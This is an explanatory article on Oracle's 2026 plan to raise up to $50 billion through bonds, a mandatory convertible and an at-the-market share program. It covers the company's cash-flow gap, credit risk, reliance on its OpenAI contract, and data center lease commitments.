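# Oracle's $50 billion debt and equity raise for AI data centers (February 2026)

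## Why Oracle needed outside money by early 2026

On 1 February 2026, Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, announced a plan to raise $45 to $50 billion that year for data centers. About half would come from selling bonds and about half from selling shares and securities that later turn into shares. Oracle (2026) listed AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI among the customers that had already contracted for the computing power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly accounted for more than half of Oracle's contracted business.

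For decades Oracle had paid for its equipment out of what its business earned. By the winter of 2025–26, it planned to spend more than twice as much on equipment in a year as the business earned, and lenders, shareholders, suppliers or customers had to provide the difference.

### From databases to data centers

Oracle's original product is database software, which banks, hospitals and governments use to store and look up their records. Customers buy a license, then pay every year for updates and technical help. This support income was nearly flat, at $19.6 billion in the year to May 2024 and $19.5 billion in the year to May 2025, according to Oracle's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The Miami Herald reported that the older products had high profit margins and needed little upfront spending.

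(Oracle keeps its accounts by a fiscal year, or FY, that ends on 31 May and takes its name from the year in which it ends. FY2026, for example, ran from June 2025 to May 2026. This matters more than it might seem to, for reasons that come up below.)

Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the part of the company that rents out computing power, has quite different economics. For years it trailed Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing from them. Then AI developers, who need many thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and run large models, began looking for chips wherever they could find them. Oracle usually leases a building and its power supply from a developer and fills the building with servers at its own expense, so it has to pay for the chips before customers start paying rent.

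Oracle's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as servers, tripled from $6.9 billion in FY2024 to $21.2 billion in FY2025. The existing business was healthy, and the cash produced by its operations rose 12%, from $18.7 billion to $20.8 billion. But free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capital expenditure, fell from $11.8 billion to minus $0.4 billion. Treasury & Risk (2025) noted that it had not been negative since 1992.

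Oracle also entered the AI boom with more debt than its rivals. It had borrowed heavily during the 2010s to buy other companies and buy back its own shares, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026). On 31 May 2025 it owed about $92.6 billion and held $10.8 billion in cash. The Stack observed that the larger hyperscalers were paying for their data centers mostly from their own cash, while Oracle borrowed to keep up.

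### September 2025: a very large contract and an $18 billion bond sale

In its results for the quarter to August 2025, Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up from $138 billion three months earlier. The backlog (formally "remaining performance obligations", or RPO) is contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet earned. A customer who signs up for five years of computing at $1 billion a year adds $5 billion to the backlog on signing, but nothing to revenue until the service starts.

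Most of the $317 billion increase came from OpenAI. It had signed a five-year contract worth about $300 billion, beginning in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. Oracle's shares reached a record on 10 September, and the company was briefly worth almost $1 trillion. Within a week, *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (Nolan, 2025) described renewed fears that investment in AI had run ahead of any likely return.

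Oracle had to buy chips in 2025, before a contract beginning in 2027 would bring in any rent. On 24 September it sold $18 billion of senior notes, which are bonds backed by the company's general promise to pay rather than by a particular asset. Interest ranged from 4.45% on the notes due in 2030 to 5.95% on those due in 2055, according to Simpson Thacher's *Oracle Completes $18 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2025). The six-part sale also included a 40-year bond, which is rare.

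Investors judge a bond's price by its credit spread, the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Oracle's 40-year bond had a spread of 137 basis points, so if the matching Treasury had yielded 4.70%, Oracle's bond would have yielded 6.07%. The banks had first suggested a spread of about 165 basis points, but they could offer less because orders peaked at nearly $88 billion, almost five times the amount on sale.

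Lenders were eager to lend to Oracle in September. Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Treasury & Risk that this was because the customers had "already come" and the contracts were in place, so Oracle only had to build. Even so, the price of insurance against an Oracle default rose on the day of the debt sale to its highest since May. The research firm CreditSights estimated that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028.

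Another $38 billion followed about seven weeks later, in loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. In January, some buyers of the September bonds sued, saying Oracle should have warned them of the further borrowing.

### December 2025: the spending forecast reaches $50 billion

Oracle kept raising its forecast for capital expenditure in FY2026. In June 2025 it expected to spend a little over $25 billion, and management said that number might turn out to be too low, as Barchart reported. The forecast rose to $35 billion by September and to about $50 billion on 10 December, when Oracle reported its results for the quarter to November.

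Oracle's capital expenditure for the quarter was about $12 billion, while analysts had expected $8.25 billion (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). Operations brought in only $2.1 billion in cash, so free cash flow was minus $10 billion. But Oracle (2025) reported that cloud infrastructure revenue had risen 68% to $4.1 billion and the backlog had risen to $523 billion. Revenue from software, its older core business, fell 3%.

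Oracle had spent roughly $20.5 billion in the first half of FY2026. To reach $50 billion for the year, it would have to spend another $29.5 billion between December and May. Its operations had produced $22.3 billion in cash over the previous twelve months, or about $11 billion per half-year. At that rate, Oracle would fall about $18 billion short over those six months, before paying dividends or repaying existing debt.

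Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, said the extra $15 billion of spending would add $4 billion to revenue in FY2027, and left the FY2026 revenue forecast unchanged at $67 billion. Equipment earns revenue for several years, so a first-year return of that size doesn't make it a bad purchase, but Oracle needs outside money to cover the cost in the meantime. Kehring also argued that the gap between spending and revenue was shorter than people supposed, because Oracle pays nothing on a leased data center until the developer hands it over, and buys the equipment very late in the process.

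In the following months people often confused two different sums of about $50 billion. The December figure is a spending forecast for June 2025 to May 2026 (FY2026), while the February figure is a fundraising target for January to December 2026. Calendar 2026 covers the last five months of FY2026 and the first seven of FY2027, which is why the results that Oracle (2026) published in September 2026 are labeled "Q1". Barchart (2026) confused the two sums when it wrote that Oracle had raised its capital expenditure budget from $15 billion to $50 billion and was raising the entire amount through equity and debt. The budget had risen *by* $15 billion, from $35 billion. Eight months of FY2026 had also passed when Oracle announced the raise, and any money raised after May could only pay for spending in FY2027 or later.

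### Oracle's shares and debt before the announcement

Oracle's shares had already lost about a third of their value since their September record when they fell another 11%, to $198.85, the day after the December results. In January 2026 they fell 15.6%, their fourth losing month in a row, according to Malik (2026), in *Oracle Draws Retail Attention After Plan To Raise Up To $50B*. That left them about 50% below the record, a loss of roughly $460 billion in market value, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*. Comparing with the record makes the shares' performance look a little worse, because the record followed a steep climb, and over twelve months the shares were nearly flat.

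The debt market is a better gauge of doubts about whether Oracle could pay. One common measure is the price of a credit default swap (CDS), which insures against a borrower's default. The yearly price is quoted in basis points. At 141 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $141,000 a year. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) reported that five-year insurance on Oracle cost 80 basis points in mid-November, then the highest in about two years. The price reached 141 on 11 December, the highest since April 2009, and was 160 by 27 January, according to Sanjay's *Chamath Palihapitiya's Nervous 'Gulp' A Sign Of Things To Come?* (2026).

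Those prices reflected demand for the swaps as well as the chance of default, since heavy buying of insurance pushes up its price whatever the buyers think of the borrower. Banks that had made construction loans linked to Oracle were buying the swaps to protect themselves. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported trading of about $9.2 billion over the ten weeks to 5 December, against $410 million a year earlier. Other investors watched the swaps as a barometer for AI as a whole. Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune that Oracle's CDS came up on the opening screen every morning. But Oracle's ordinary bonds weakened too. On 11 December the spread on a bond due in 2055 widened by 20 basis points, to 196.

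Oracle's debt had been trading like speculative-grade, or "junk", debt for weeks before the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), even though its credit ratings were still investment grade. Oracle was rated Baa2 at Moody's and BBB at the other two big agencies, according to BondbloX. A one-step downgrade would have taken it to the lowest investment grade, BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and a second would have taken it into junk. Many funds and insurers limit how much junk they hold, and a company that drops into it usually pays more to borrow.

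Individual projects were also having trouble getting financed. Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, had been in talks to back a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle would run for OpenAI. It pulled out over the debt terms and repayment structure, according to press accounts cited in Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. Banks were struggling to sell on the $38 billion of loans for projects in Texas and Wisconsin. According to Capacity, the investment bank TD Cowen wrote in January that US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked data centers and that developers who leased to Oracle had difficulty finding finance. Oracle depends on such developers to put up the buildings. On the last weekend of January, a newspaper reported that Nvidia might back off a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion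 as AI debt piles up* (2026) says the report rattled investors. If OpenAI ran short of money, it might be unable to meet its contract with Oracle.

### What Oracle had not yet said

Much of the anxiety came from not knowing how much money Oracle needed to raise for its AI plans. Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked for the amount in the first question of the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, held on 10 December. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said it was hard to answer exactly, because some customers might bring their own chips and some suppliers might rent chips to Oracle and collect payment as the customers paid. He had seen analysts' estimates of upwards of $100 billion and expected Oracle to need "less, if not substantially less", which could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion.

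Oracle made one firm commitment on the call, which was to keep its investment-grade rating. IFR calls this a major shift for a company that had never had a formal debt policy. Oracle's rating could fall only one notch and still be investment grade, and analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative until around 2030. Oracle therefore could not be sure of keeping its commitment if it financed the full cost with debt on its own balance sheet.

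Selling new shares would avoid hurting Oracle's credit rating but would dilute existing shareholders, since each share would represent a smaller fraction of the company. Oracle had about 2.8 billion shares. To raise $10 billion at the 11 December price, it would have had to issue about 50 million more, reducing a 1% stake to about 0.98%. At half that price it would have had to issue twice as many, so every fall in the stock increased the dilution needed to raise the same amount. Most investors seem to have assumed that Oracle would avoid selling shares. A banker who worked on the February financing told IFR that the earlier perception was "it would be all debt funded".

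Morgan Stanley's credit analysts warned in November that the price of Oracle's CDS could approach 200 basis points if the company kept saying little about its financing, and by late January it had risen much of the way to that level. Bank of America's analysts called the lack of clarity about hyperscalers' borrowing "the key risk going into 2026" (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*). On 31 January, Oracle still had not told investors how much it would borrow or in what form.

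## What Oracle announced and sold in February 2026

On Sunday 1 February 2026, Oracle told investors that it aimed to raise $45 to $50 billion in gross cash proceeds during calendar 2026, before deducting bank fees or any repayment of older debt. Oracle said that the roughly even mix of debt and equity would keep its balance sheet solidly investment grade. Its board had already approved the transactions.

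Oracle planned to raise the debt half through a single bond sale early in the year. For the equity half, it would sell mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into common shares. It would also set up an at-the-market program, which lets a company sell new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. Goldman Sachs led the bond sale, and Citigroup led both equity transactions.

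Oracle agreed terms for the bonds and the convertible on Monday 2 February, and received the bond money on Wednesday and the convertible money on Thursday. Together they raised $30 billion. The other $20 billion was the share program, which Oracle had authorized but did not have to use. Freshfields (2026), the law firm that advised Oracle, described the package as $50 billion of offerings, which counts the whole share program as if Oracle had sold it.

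The even split between debt and equity depended on shares that Oracle had yet to sell. Without them, Oracle would have raised $30 billion, 83% of it debt. To reach the bottom of its target range, it would have to sell another $15 billion of stock, which would lower debt to 56% of the total.

IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) gives analysts' forecasts, collected by LSEG, for Oracle's free cash flow: minus $23.6 billion in FY2026, minus $21.4 billion in FY2027 and minus $17.9 billion in FY2028. The three-year shortfall is $62.9 billion before dividends and debt repayments. Oracle had already covered part of the FY2026 shortfall with its September bonds. On those forecasts, the $50 billion February plan would keep Oracle funded well into FY2028, but only if it sold most of the shares.

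Oracle told the public that the money was for data centers to serve customers who had already signed contracts, but its legal filings allow other uses. Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the new shares lists the use of proceeds as "general corporate purposes", which may include equipment, debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks. The bond filings have the same wording. This language is standard, and Oracle had an obvious use for the cash, but buyers of these securities got no contractual right to have it spent on data centers.

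### The notes: $25 billion

The bonds were senior unsecured notes in eight parts, or tranches, with different repayment dates. Oracle listed their terms in a filing dated 4 February. The last column below is calculated from the amounts and rates.

| Due | Amount | Interest rate | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (floating rate) | $0.50 billion | SOFR + 1.11% | varies |
| 2029 | $3.00 billion | 4.55% | $137 million |
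| 2031 | $3.50 billion | 4.95% | $173 million |
| 2033 | $3.00 billion | 5.35% | $161 million |
| 2036 | $5.00 billion | 5.70% | $285 million |
| 2046 | $2.25 billion | 6.55% | $147 million |
| 2056 | $5.00 billion | 6.70% | $335 million |
| 2066 | $2.75 billion | 6.85% | $188 million |

On the small floating-rate tranche, Oracle pays 1.11 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury bonds. The seven fixed-rate tranches cost Oracle about $1.43 billion a year in interest, at an average rate of 5.8%. That interest equals about 6% of the cash its operations had produced over the previous twelve months.

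Lenders demanded much higher interest rates on Oracle's longer-term notes than on its shorter-term ones. They also demanded more than in September, when Oracle's 30-year notes paid 5.95%, compared with 6.70% in February. The difference adds $37.5 million a year in interest on $5 billion. Coupons depend on Treasury yields as well as the market's opinion of the borrower, so the increase is only a rough guide to how that opinion had changed. Oracle still had plenty of lenders, with orders exceeding $125 billion.

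Oracle has to repay $3.5 billion of the notes in February 2029 and another $3.5 billion in 2031. The remaining $18 billion falls due in 2033 or later. OpenAI's five-year contract, if it starts in 2027 as planned, will have ended by then. Buyers of the longer notes were therefore relying on Oracle's business in the 2030s and beyond, as well as the contracts that prompted the borrowing.

If Oracle went bankrupt, holders of the notes would rank equally with its other unsecured lenders and ahead of its shareholders. Lenders with collateral would come first, up to the value of that collateral. Creditors of Oracle's subsidiaries would have first claim on the subsidiaries' assets, because only the parent company owes money on the notes.

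A bond's covenants are the legal promises that come with it. Oracle's standard covenants, in the base prospectus attached to the share filing, do not limit how much it may borrow, which is common for investment-grade companies. They mainly restrict borrowing against collateral. If Oracle pledges assets to another lender, it generally has to give the noteholders equal security.

The covenant has large exceptions, though. Oracle may pledge newly bought property to whoever finances the purchase, if it does so within 24 months. A similar exception covers construction. Outside these and some smaller exceptions, Oracle may still take on secured debt of up to 25% of its net worth. The purchase exception could matter a good deal because Oracle is about to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of servers. It could borrow against them, and the new lender would then have first claim on them. A related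 covenant, which also has exceptions, restricts selling property and leasing it back for three years or more. Both covenants bind only the parent company, not its subsidiaries.

Noteholders can demand early repayment if Oracle defaults. The standard list of defaults covers interest that is 30 days late, a missed repayment of principal, bankruptcy, and a breach of covenant that continues for 90 days after formal notice. It does not include a downgrade to junk or another bond sale.

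Bond investors probably cared most about Oracle's statement that it "does not expect to issue additional bonds" during 2026 beyond this sale. IFR reported this as a promise not to return to the debt markets that year, but Oracle stated only an expectation, which noteholders cannot enforce. In the same press release, Oracle warned that its plans could change if customers delayed purchases or could not fund their commitments, if data centers ran late, or if new business made it rethink how much capital it needed. It also took on no duty to update the statement, except as required by law. The statement covered only bonds, so Oracle could still use bank loans, leases and credit from suppliers.

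Oracle still had reasons to keep to the statement. Lenders may charge a company more if it goes back on its stated plans, and buyers of Oracle's September bonds were already suing over what it had told them about future borrowing. Oracle repeated the expectation in March, when it reported that it had raised $30 billion within days of the announcement.

Oracle also stated a commitment to staying investment grade, first in December and again in February, but did not write it into the standard covenants either.

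### The mandatory convertible: $5 billion

With a mandatory convertible, a company sells shares now and delivers them later. The buyer pays up front, collects a fixed dividend, usually for about three years, and then receives common stock whether or not the price has gone up. The holder of an ordinary convertible bond can refuse the shares and ask for the money back.

Oracle issued preferred shares with a face value of $100,000 each (Oracle, 2026). Few people could trade shares that large, so it divided each one into 2,000 depositary shares of $50 and sold 100 million of them. They trade on the New York Stock Exchange under their own symbol. The dividend is 6.5%, or $3.25 a year on each depositary share and $325 million a year on the whole issue.

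The number of common shares that a holder eventually receives depends on two prices. The reference price, P, is what Oracle's common stock cost when the convertible was sold. IFR gives this as $160.06, the closing price on 2 February. The other price, S, is what the stock costs at conversion. Oracle set a conversion premium of 25%, which makes 1.25P, or $200.08, the second important threshold. For each $1,000 invested, the holder receives:

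- 1000/P shares, if S is at or below P
- 1000/S shares, if S is between P and 1.25P
- 1000/(1.25P) shares, if S is above 1.25P

Here is one example from each range. The lowest price, $136.48, is where Oracle's stock closed at the end of that same week.

| Share price at conversion | Shares per $1,000 | Value of those shares | New shares for the whole $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $136.48 | 6.248 | $853 | 31.2 million |
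| $180.00 | 5.556 | $1,000 | 27.8 million |
| $250.00 | 4.998 | $1,250 | 25.0 million |

At $136.48, the holder takes the same loss as if they had bought common stock at $160.06. At $180, they get their $1,000 back, because the number of shares they receive falls as the price rises. At $250, they make a smaller profit than a common shareholder, whose $1,000 would have grown to $1,562. Above the upper threshold, the convertible is worth 80% of what the same investment in common stock would be. In effect, the holder gives up the first 25% of any rise in return for the dividend.

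The depositary shares that Oracle sold at $50 had traded as high as $70.41 and were at about $34 in early December 2026, according to Upstox's quote page *Oracle Share Price* (2026).

The attraction for Oracle is that it would issue fewer shares if its stock recovers. It would issue about 31 million at a share price of $160.06 or below, and 25 million at $200.08 or above. But the preferred dividend is about as high as the interest on the 20-year notes and, unlike interest, does not reduce Oracle's taxable profit.

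Oracle fixed the size of the issue and the premium in advance and let investors bid on the dividend. The banks had suggested a dividend between 6.25% and 7.25%, so the final 6.5% was a fairly good result for Oracle. Bankers told IFR that Oracle could have sold more. It also left out the usual option to enlarge the sale by 15%, which would have raised another $750 million. Even at $5 billion, the issue was among the largest of its kind, a little behind the $5.75 billion that Boeing sold in 2024.

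Rating agencies may count a security like this partly or wholly as equity when they assess a company's debt, mainly because Oracle settles it in shares and so won't have $5 billion to repay or refinance at the end. The dividend is also more flexible than interest. Oracle may pay it in cash, common stock (within limits) or a mixture. If Oracle misses a payment, the unpaid amount accumulates, and Oracle generally can't pay dividends on its common stock or buy any back until it has caught up. A missed dividend isn't one of the listed defaults on the notes.

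Until it converts, however, the convertible resembles debt. Holders expect $325 million a year, and in a liquidation they would be paid after lenders but before common shareholders. A rating agency focused mainly on Oracle's cash over the next two years might reasonably count only part of it as equity.

### The at-the-market program: up to $20 billion

Oracle planned to raise most of the equity through the share program. When Oracle wants to sell, it sends its banks a notice stating how many shares to offer, on which dates and at what minimum price. The banks sell the shares on the market, and Oracle receives the cash one business day after each sale. The banks take a commission of up to 0.50%, which would be up to $100 million on the full $20 billion. Five banks signed up on 2 February and ten more joined the next day.

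Oracle can also arrange a "forward" sale, in which it agrees with a bank on a price, or a formula for setting one, and delivers the shares later. Meanwhile, the bank borrows shares from other investors and sells them. This lets Oracle pass on some or all of the risk that its stock will fall, but Oracle gets no money until it delivers the shares.

A company that sells a large block of stock at once usually has to offer a discount. Selling gradually avoids most of that discount, but nobody knows in advance how many shares the company will sell, or for how much. Oracle had no obligation to sell any shares and could suspend the program at any time. It committed only to reporting its sales at least once a quarter. IFR expected Oracle to sell over the following weeks, while Oracle had said only that it would sell "flexibly over time".

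The equity raise dilutes existing shareholders. Oracle calculated an example in its prospectus using a share price of $164.58, the close on 30 January. The table compares this with the same calculation at $136.48, the price a week later. Both start from the 2,872.6 million shares outstanding at the end of November 2025.

| | At $164.58 | At $136.48 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares needed to raise $20 billion | 121.5 million | 146.5 million |
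| New shares as a percentage of existing shares | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| What a 1% stake becomes | 0.959% | 0.951% |

The week's fall in the stock price therefore meant Oracle would have to sell 25 million more shares to raise the same $20 billion. If the convertible also turned into stock at $136.48, the sale and the conversion together would add 178 million shares, or 6.2% of the total. At the September record, when the stock was worth about twice its January price, Oracle could have raised the $20 billion with roughly 61 million new shares, or 2.1%.

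These percentages measure lost ownership and overstate the loss in money. A shareholder whose stake falls from 1% to 0.959% owns a smaller part of a company that has $20 billion more in cash. If Oracle sells the stock at a fair price, the two effects cancel out. Shareholders lose if the stock turns out to have been underpriced, or if Oracle earns too little on what it buys with the money.

By 12 June, Oracle had issued few of the new shares. Its annual report for FY2026, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists 2,880.5 million shares outstanding on that date, only about 6 million more than in mid-January. Some of those 6 million may have gone to employees.

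### Why lenders wanted equity, and what it cost shareholders

Lenders like a company to sell shares because it never has to repay that money. If the data centers earn less than Oracle hopes, shareholders absorb the first losses, so the more they have invested, the larger the losses must be before lenders lose anything.

IFR put Oracle's debt at almost $133 billion after the February sale, about six times the $22.3 billion of cash its operations had produced in the previous twelve months. If Oracle had borrowed the entire $50 billion, its debt would have been about $158 billion, or seven times that cash flow. At the average rate on the February notes, the additional $25 billion would have cost about $1.45 billion a year in interest.

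(There is a much larger figure in the share prospectus, where Oracle told buyers that $174.5 billion of "indebtedness" ranked ahead of common stock at the end of November. IFR's total implies about $108 billion at that point. Oracle gave no breakdown next to the larger figure, which presumably includes obligations other than bonds and loans.)

The timing surprised Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, who had thought Oracle would hold equity in reserve until it was in greater danger of becoming a "fallen angel", a company that drops from investment grade to junk. In comments published in Markets Media Europe's *Investor Demand* (2026), they wrote that Oracle seemed to recognize it needed more equity to support its balance sheet because renting out GPUs takes so much capital. They expected bond investors to welcome the plan at first, but remained cautious about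 the longer term because the building program would go on for years.

A portfolio manager similarly told IFR that Oracle knew it could not rely on investment-grade lenders for everything. Bloomberg also attributed bond investors' improved mood to the equity half of the plan. According to IFR, the equity helped Oracle get better terms on its notes, and the three big rating agencies left its ratings unchanged.

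Those lenders were counting on equity that Oracle mostly had not raised yet. By the time they handed over their $25 billion, Oracle had agreed to sell $5 billion of convertible stock and had permission to sell the rest of the planned equity through a share-sale program. If Oracle never used the program, the lenders would have no claim against it, because the share sales, like the decision to issue no further bonds, were only a stated plan.

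Shareholders had the opposite worry. Oracle warned in the prospectus that even the expectation of large share sales could lower the stock price and make it harder to raise equity later. Potential buyers in February knew that Oracle might sell up to $20 billion of stock. At a lower price, it would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, which could push the price down a bit further.

Oracle could break that cycle by setting a high minimum price in its instructions to the banks, or by not selling any shares. Either choice would protect shareholders but leave lenders with a more indebted company than Oracle described to them on 1 February. By the end of that first week, the stock was already 17% below the price in Oracle's example.

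## What the customer contracts commit Oracle to build

When Oracle announced the raise, it said the money would serve "contracted demand" from OpenAI and other large customers. Oracle reports the total value of these contracts in the notes to its audited accounts. Close to half of that value comes from OpenAI, which spends about twice as much as it earns. Oracle has signed data center leases that last at least three times as long as the OpenAI contract.

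Oracle's list of customers makes demand look more evenly spread than it is, and Oracle does not publish the size of each contract. Some customers also have other business with Oracle. AMD and Nvidia make the kind of chips used in its data centers, and Oracle owns 15% of TikTok's US joint venture, according to its FY2026 annual report. A contract with a supplier or an affiliate is as binding as any other, but it is weaker evidence of demand from independent buyers.

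### From signature to cash

A contract's full value enters Oracle's backlog at signing and leaves gradually as Oracle delivers the service. For example, a five-year contract at $1 billion a year, for a data center that will open a year after signing, adds $5 billion to the backlog. Oracle normally receives no money from the customer until the data center opens, though it has to get the equipment ready before then. Once the service starts, Oracle records about $83 million of revenue a month, and the backlog falls by the same amount. Oracle sends its cloud bills monthly, quarterly or annually, and customers generally have 30 days to pay. If this customer fails two years into the service, the remaining $3 billion drops out of the backlog, and Oracle may never receive any of it.

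Oracle excludes certain usage-based fees from the backlog, so the figure is conservative in that respect. But it covers the whole company, including software support and business applications that need few new data centers. It also measures revenue rather than profit, and Oracle has to pay for chips, rent, electricity and interest out of that revenue.

Oracle's backlog was $638 billion on 31 May 2026, and customers had paid $15.4 billion of it, or 2.4%, in advance.

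Oracle expected to turn about 12% of the $638 billion, or $77 billion, into revenue within a year. It expected another 34% over the following two years and 34% over the two years after that, or about $108 billion a year, with the remaining 20%, or $128 billion, coming later. Oracle's total revenue in FY2026 was $67.4 billion. It can reach $108 billion a year from existing contracts only if many data centers open on time.

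The table shows Oracle's backlog starting just before the OpenAI contract. The last column is that contract's reported $300 billion value divided by each backlog total.

| Date | Backlog | Change | Main source of the increase | $300 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | $138 billion | | | |
| 31 August 2025 | $455 billion | +$317 billion | OpenAI | 66% |
| 30 November 2025 | $523 billion | +$68 billion | Meta, Nvidia and others | 57% |
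| 28 February 2026 | $553 billion | +$30 billion | AI contracts, mostly with chips the customer pays for | 54% |
| 31 May 2026 | $638 billion | +$85 billion | The same | 47% |
| 31 August 2026 | $664 billion | +$26 billion | The same | 45% |

The latest figure available at the time of the raise was $523 billion.

Deliveries reduce the backlog, so Oracle needs a lot of new business to keep it level. At the pace Oracle expected in May, deliveries would have removed about $19 billion over the summer of 2026. The backlog still rose by $26 billion, which implies about $45 billion of new and renewed contracts of all kinds. Oracle (2026) put the new AI contracts at more than $30 billion.

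### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Estimates of OpenAI's share of the backlog have fallen over the year, from more than half around the time of the raise to about half in July 2026 and about 45% in one November estimate. The table suggests that new contracts with other customers caused the decline, since they shrink OpenAI's share even if its own contract is still worth about $300 billion. Dividing $300 billion by the latest backlog gives nearly the same percentages, so the estimates may not be independent measurements. A falling share does not mean that Oracle is counting on less money from OpenAI.

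OpenAI's share of current revenue is much smaller. No customer accounted for 10% of Oracle's revenue in FY2026, so OpenAI brought in less than $6.7 billion that year. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year. Oracle's whole infrastructure business brought in $7.4 billion in the quarter to August 2026, or about $30 billion a year at that rate. To serve OpenAI alone, Oracle would need capacity worth about twice what that business now sells.

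Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of data center capacity in the same quarter. According to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the September earnings call, this was 73% of the capacity that Oracle delivered in all of FY2026. Oracle also delivered more than 300,000 GPUs between the end of May and 10 September.

### Who pays for what at a data center

The developers that lease buildings to Oracle borrow most of the cost of each site. Lenders make these loans because Oracle has signed a long lease whose rent should repay them. Oracle then installs chips that it has bought or rented, and counts on the customer's payments to cover the chips and the rent.

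| | Pays for | Expects to get the money back from | How long that income is promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Land, building, power supply | Oracle's rent | 15 to 19 years on the newer leases |
| Oracle | Rent, chips, electricity | The customer's payments | 5 years in OpenAI's case |
| OpenAI | Computing | Its own customers, and investors in the meantime | Varies |

The developers, to whom Oracle owes rent, have borrowed $72 billion for the data centers, more than the $50 billion that Oracle planned to raise for itself in 2026. The total includes $38 billion of loans for the sites in Texas and Wisconsin and an $18 billion loan for a campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter. The remaining $16 billion is financing for the Michigan project, obtained after Blue Owl declined to back it in December 2025.

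If OpenAI stops paying Oracle, Oracle still owes the developers rent, so the developers' lenders lose money only if Oracle gets into trouble as well. A developer's cost of borrowing therefore depends heavily on Oracle's credit. In one case Oracle also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a developer's own borrowing, due in September 2026, which Oracle would have to repay if the developer could not.

The sites are at different stages. In a statement on 20 November 2026, Oracle described its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, as nearly complete. Shackelford, another Texas campus, will use about a gigawatt of power. It had all its permits, and Oracle expected racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to be handed over within weeks.

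Project Jupiter was further behind. Bloomberg had reported that construction of the site's gas pipeline was running late, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article based on CNBC's coverage of Oracle's September results. Oracle was still applying for an air-emissions permit. Hilary Maxson, its chief financial officer, saw no sign that the New Mexico project or any other would miss the schedule on which Oracle's FY2027 forecast was based.

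A late building hurts the developer first, because Oracle pays no rent until the handover while interest on the developer's loan keeps accruing. Oracle also can't start earning revenue from the site. If the building is ready but the chips are late, Oracle has to pay rent on space that earns nothing. Its annual report says late components could also lead to penalties in some cases.

### Rent that outlasts the contracts

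At the end of August 2026, Oracle had committed to $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*. The total was $260 billion in May. It was $248 billion in December 2025, according to the CreditSights report *Oracle Lease Commits* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025). A lease leaves this total when Oracle takes over the building, so the new leases Oracle signed add up to more than the increase.

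Under accounting rules, a lease stays off the balance sheet until it begins, when Oracle records the value of the future rent as a liability. Oracle's lease liabilities rose from $16.4 billion to $37.9 billion in FY2026, not including the $288 billion for leases that haven't begun.

The $288 billion in new lease commitments comes to about $17 billion a year if spread evenly over 17 years, the middle of the range Oracle gave in May. Oracle paid $3 billion for its leases in FY2026. Future rent is worth less than the same sum today, so the total overstates the burden compared with ordinary debt. At the 5.7% annual rate Oracle uses to discount its existing leases, the new ones would be worth about $181 billion on the day they began, compared with $125 billion in notes and other borrowings at the end of August.

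Most of the $288 billion of rent on Oracle's new leases falls due later than most of the revenue its customers have promised. The rent is less than half of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, and while the OpenAI contract runs, its $60 billion a year would cover the rent on all the new leases more than three times over, though Oracle would also have to pay for chips and electricity. If the rent is again spread evenly, only $85 billion falls in the first five years of each lease, and the other $203 billion falls later. Of the $638 billion backlog in May, Oracle expected to earn only about $128 billion after the first five years, and some of that is unrelated to AI data centers.

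Oracle therefore needs its customers to renew, or new ones to replace them, to pay for roughly the last two-thirds of each lease. Its annual report says the length and pricing of its data center leases typically do not match those of its customer contracts. If customers leave, Oracle might be unable to re-let the space, use it for something else or transfer the lease to another company on acceptable terms. Some leases already in force include an option to end them early. Oracle has not said how many of the new ones do, and the exit terms of the OpenAI contract are not public.

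Oracle can cut back on chips more easily than on buildings. At the end of May, it had $13.3 billion of binding purchase obligations, mostly for electricity, and it later signed another $19 billion for cloud equipment over five years. Those commitments are far less than the $55.7 billion it spent on capital expenditure in FY2026, and Oracle says it can change the timing of some of its spending. If demand weakened, it could probably stop ordering chips for unfinished sites, but it would still owe rent on the buildings as developers completed them.

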